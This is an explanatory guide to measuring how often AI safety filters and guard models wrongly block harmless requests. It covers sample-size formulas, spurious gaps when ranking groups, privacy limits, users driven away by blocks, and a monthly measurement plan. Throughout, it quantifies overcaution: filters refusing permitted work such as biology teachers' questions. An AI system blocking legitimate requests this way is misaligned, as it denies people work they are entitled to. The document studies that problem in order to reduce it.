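Watching users' behaviour closely also raises privacy concerns. In Scientific American, Béchard reported that leaked code from Claude Code tracks signs of user frustration. One interviewee, Bogen, asked how companies use such information to make decisions about people. A deployer can avoid much of the problem by recording only whether the user retried or left after a block, without trying to judge the user's mood.

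### How much traffic a group comparison needs

Suppose a filter blocks 0.05% of most people's harmless requests but 0.10% of those from one group. To detect the difference, a deployer needs enough requests from both groups. The usual approximation for the number per group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false-positive rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when no difference exists. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 0.0010 and 0.0005, *n* is about 47,000 harmless requests per group.

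Because almost all requests are harmless, the deployer can count all 94,000 and read only the blocked ones. It should expect to find about 47 wrongful blocks in one group and 24 in the other. Getting enough traffic is harder. If an app handles 100,000 requests a month and 2% come from the group in question, it will need almost two years to collect 47,000 from that group.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats every request as independent. One person who asks about viruses all day can produce dozens of blocks. If each user sends 50 requests and the correlation between one user's results is 0.05, the number of requests needed rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The app would then need about 162,000 requests from the group, which would take nearly seven years to collect.

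Test sets need far fewer cases because their harmless prompts are chosen to be difficult, which makes errors more common. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* calculates that if most groups have a 10% error rate, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 800 per group. Testing ten languages on both harmless and harmful prompts therefore takes 4,000 cases for a 10-point gap and 16,000 for a 5-point gap.

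Those numbers are also only valid if the cases are independent. If a test's 200 sentences were made by changing a few words in 20 templates, its precision depends more on the number of templates than on the number of sentences.

### Why a ranking always has a loser

A deployer that compares error rates across many groups will find that one group looks worst even if the filter treats them all equally. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* simulated ten groups of 100 cases each, all with a true error rate of 10%. On average, the observed error rates of the best and worst groups differed by 9.2 percentage points.

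The result follows from sampling error. With 100 cases and a true rate of 10%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 3 points. Across ten such samples, the highest and lowest rates differ on average by about 3.1 standard deviations, or a little over 9 points.

| Cases per group | Expected gap with 2 equal groups | With 10 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
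| 400 | 1.7 points | 4.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 800 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

An ordinary confidence interval around the gap doesn't solve this. In the study, intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the data many times, never included zero when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, a supposed 95% interval included it only 64% to 76% of the time.

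A better check is to shuffle the results randomly among the groups thousands of times and see how large a gap appears by chance. For PolyGuard, one of the guard models from the multilingual test, the rate of wrongful flags differed by 12.3 points between the best and worst languages. Shuffling produced an average gap of 12.6 points, so the real gap was not good evidence that the filter wrongly flagged some languages more than others. A deployer that finds a group with an unusually high rate should also test that group again on new cases, because the rate will probably fall if the group came last by bad luck.

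### Unknown groups, deleted data and changing filters

Most deployers don't know which of their users speak a dialect or have a disability, and often they shouldn't. A list of disabled customers could leak, or someone could use it to discriminate. Microsoft tells deployers to use random codes, not sensitive personal information, in the field that identifies users to its monitoring system. This protects users, but the dashboard then can't show whether blind users get blocked more often.

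A deployer could try to infer dialect from the text, but errors would make the gap in wrongful block rates look smaller. Suppose 30% of the people labelled as dialect speakers aren't. If the filter blocks 0.10% of real dialect speakers' harmless requests and 0.05% of everyone else's, the labelled group's rate will be 0.085%. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 86,000 requests per group instead of 47,000. Asking volunteers which dialect they speak is more accurate and lets people choose whether to share it, although volunteers may differ from other users.

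Deleting data protects people too, but it prevents anyone from checking the requests later. Anthropic normally keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, which is far too short for a small deployer to collect 47,000 requests from one group. The deployer can label its blocked requests each week, keep the totals and delete the text, but then it can't correct the old labels if it finds that its staff misunderstood a topic.

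The filter may also change during the measurement. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous report on a test using exam questions, notes that the provider can adjust the filter without changing the model. A rate averaged over six months could then describe a filter that is no longer in use.

A change to a filter can also move the errors from one set of requests to another. In the study of filters for AI agents, one configuration produced 92 false positives. A second fixed 57 of those but added 143 new ones. Reporting only the net increase of 86 would hide that most of the second configuration's false positives were new.

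The most misleading problem with measuring wrongful blocks is that people who get blocked too often leave, which lowers the measured rate. Suppose an app has 1,000 users who each send 100 harmless requests a month. The filter blocks 20% of requests from the 100 users who are biology teachers and 0.05% of everyone else's, for an overall rate of about 2%. If 80 of the teachers leave, the rate falls to about 0.5%, even though the filter hasn't improved.

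Provider documents may not fill these gaps. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports how often its cybersecurity filters block different kinds of work, such as secure coding, but doesn't break the rates down by who was asking. To measure blocks on defensive work, the company sampled traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Using other models' traffic was sensible because people whom Fable 5 repeatedly blocked may have stopped using it.

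The card also reports that the model seldom refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics. But Anthropic ran those tests without its production filters, so the results can't predict how often the filters will block a customer's request. A deployer that needs wrongful-block rates by dialect or disability should ask its provider for them and plan to run its own tests.

### A measurement plan for a small deployer

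A study app with 100,000 requests a month could do the following with a few days of setup and about a day of work each month:

1. Record every block separately from other errors, with the date, the filter category, and whether a fallback model answered. Record whether the user retried or left, but don't keep a profile of the user.
2. Each month, have two people independently label 100 blocked requests as harmless, dual-use with a good reason, harmful, or impossible to decide. Report the last category instead of forcing a choice.
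3. Build a test set of 200 ordinary requests. Pay students, dialect speakers, people who are learning English and disabled users to write them in their own words. Run it every week, and investigate whenever the results change.
4. Add 50 harmful requests that the filter ought to stop, and agree on the test with the provider first. A provider may otherwise suspend the app for sending them.
5. Choose one or two group comparisons in advance, based on who uses the app, and collect at least 200 test requests for each group. Don't rank ten groups with 20 requests each.
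6. Before turning on a new filter or a stricter setting, run it silently for a month if the service allows it.

The report should show both kinds of error together. For example, *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) gives the share of safe actions that a filter would interrupt and the share of dangerous ones it would miss. It counts a filter crash on a dangerous action as a miss.

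The study also computes a single score by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of harmful actions caught. The score is useful for comparing filters on a test, but a deployer shouldn't choose a filter by it. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of harmless ones scores 0.90, and so does one that catches 91% and blocks 1%. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, the first filter stops four more of them but wrongly blocks about 40,000 more harmless requests. Whether the first filter is the better choice depends on how much damage those four requests could do.

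Wrongful blocks need weights for the same reason. In this invented month, the app estimates the loss from each kind of block in minutes:

| What happened after the wrongful block | Blocks | Estimated loss per block | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model gave a good answer | 150 | 1 minute | 150 minutes |
| The user reworded the question and succeeded | 35 | 10 minutes | 350 minutes |
| The user gave up on the task | 10 | 60 minutes | 600 minutes |
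| The user had no other way to do the task | 5 | 180 minutes | 900 minutes |

The last row contains 2.5% of the blocks but 45% of the lost time. Halving the number of blocks in the first row would reduce total blocks by more than a third, but would reduce lost time by only about 4%. Helping the five people in the last row would save far more time, even though the block rate would barely change.

The weights are guesses, so the deployer should ask some blocked users how much time they lost and publish the unweighted counts as well. It should also weight missed harmful requests by severity. If the filter misses 3 of the 50 harmful test requests, the deployer should report that the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 16%, and describe the three misses.
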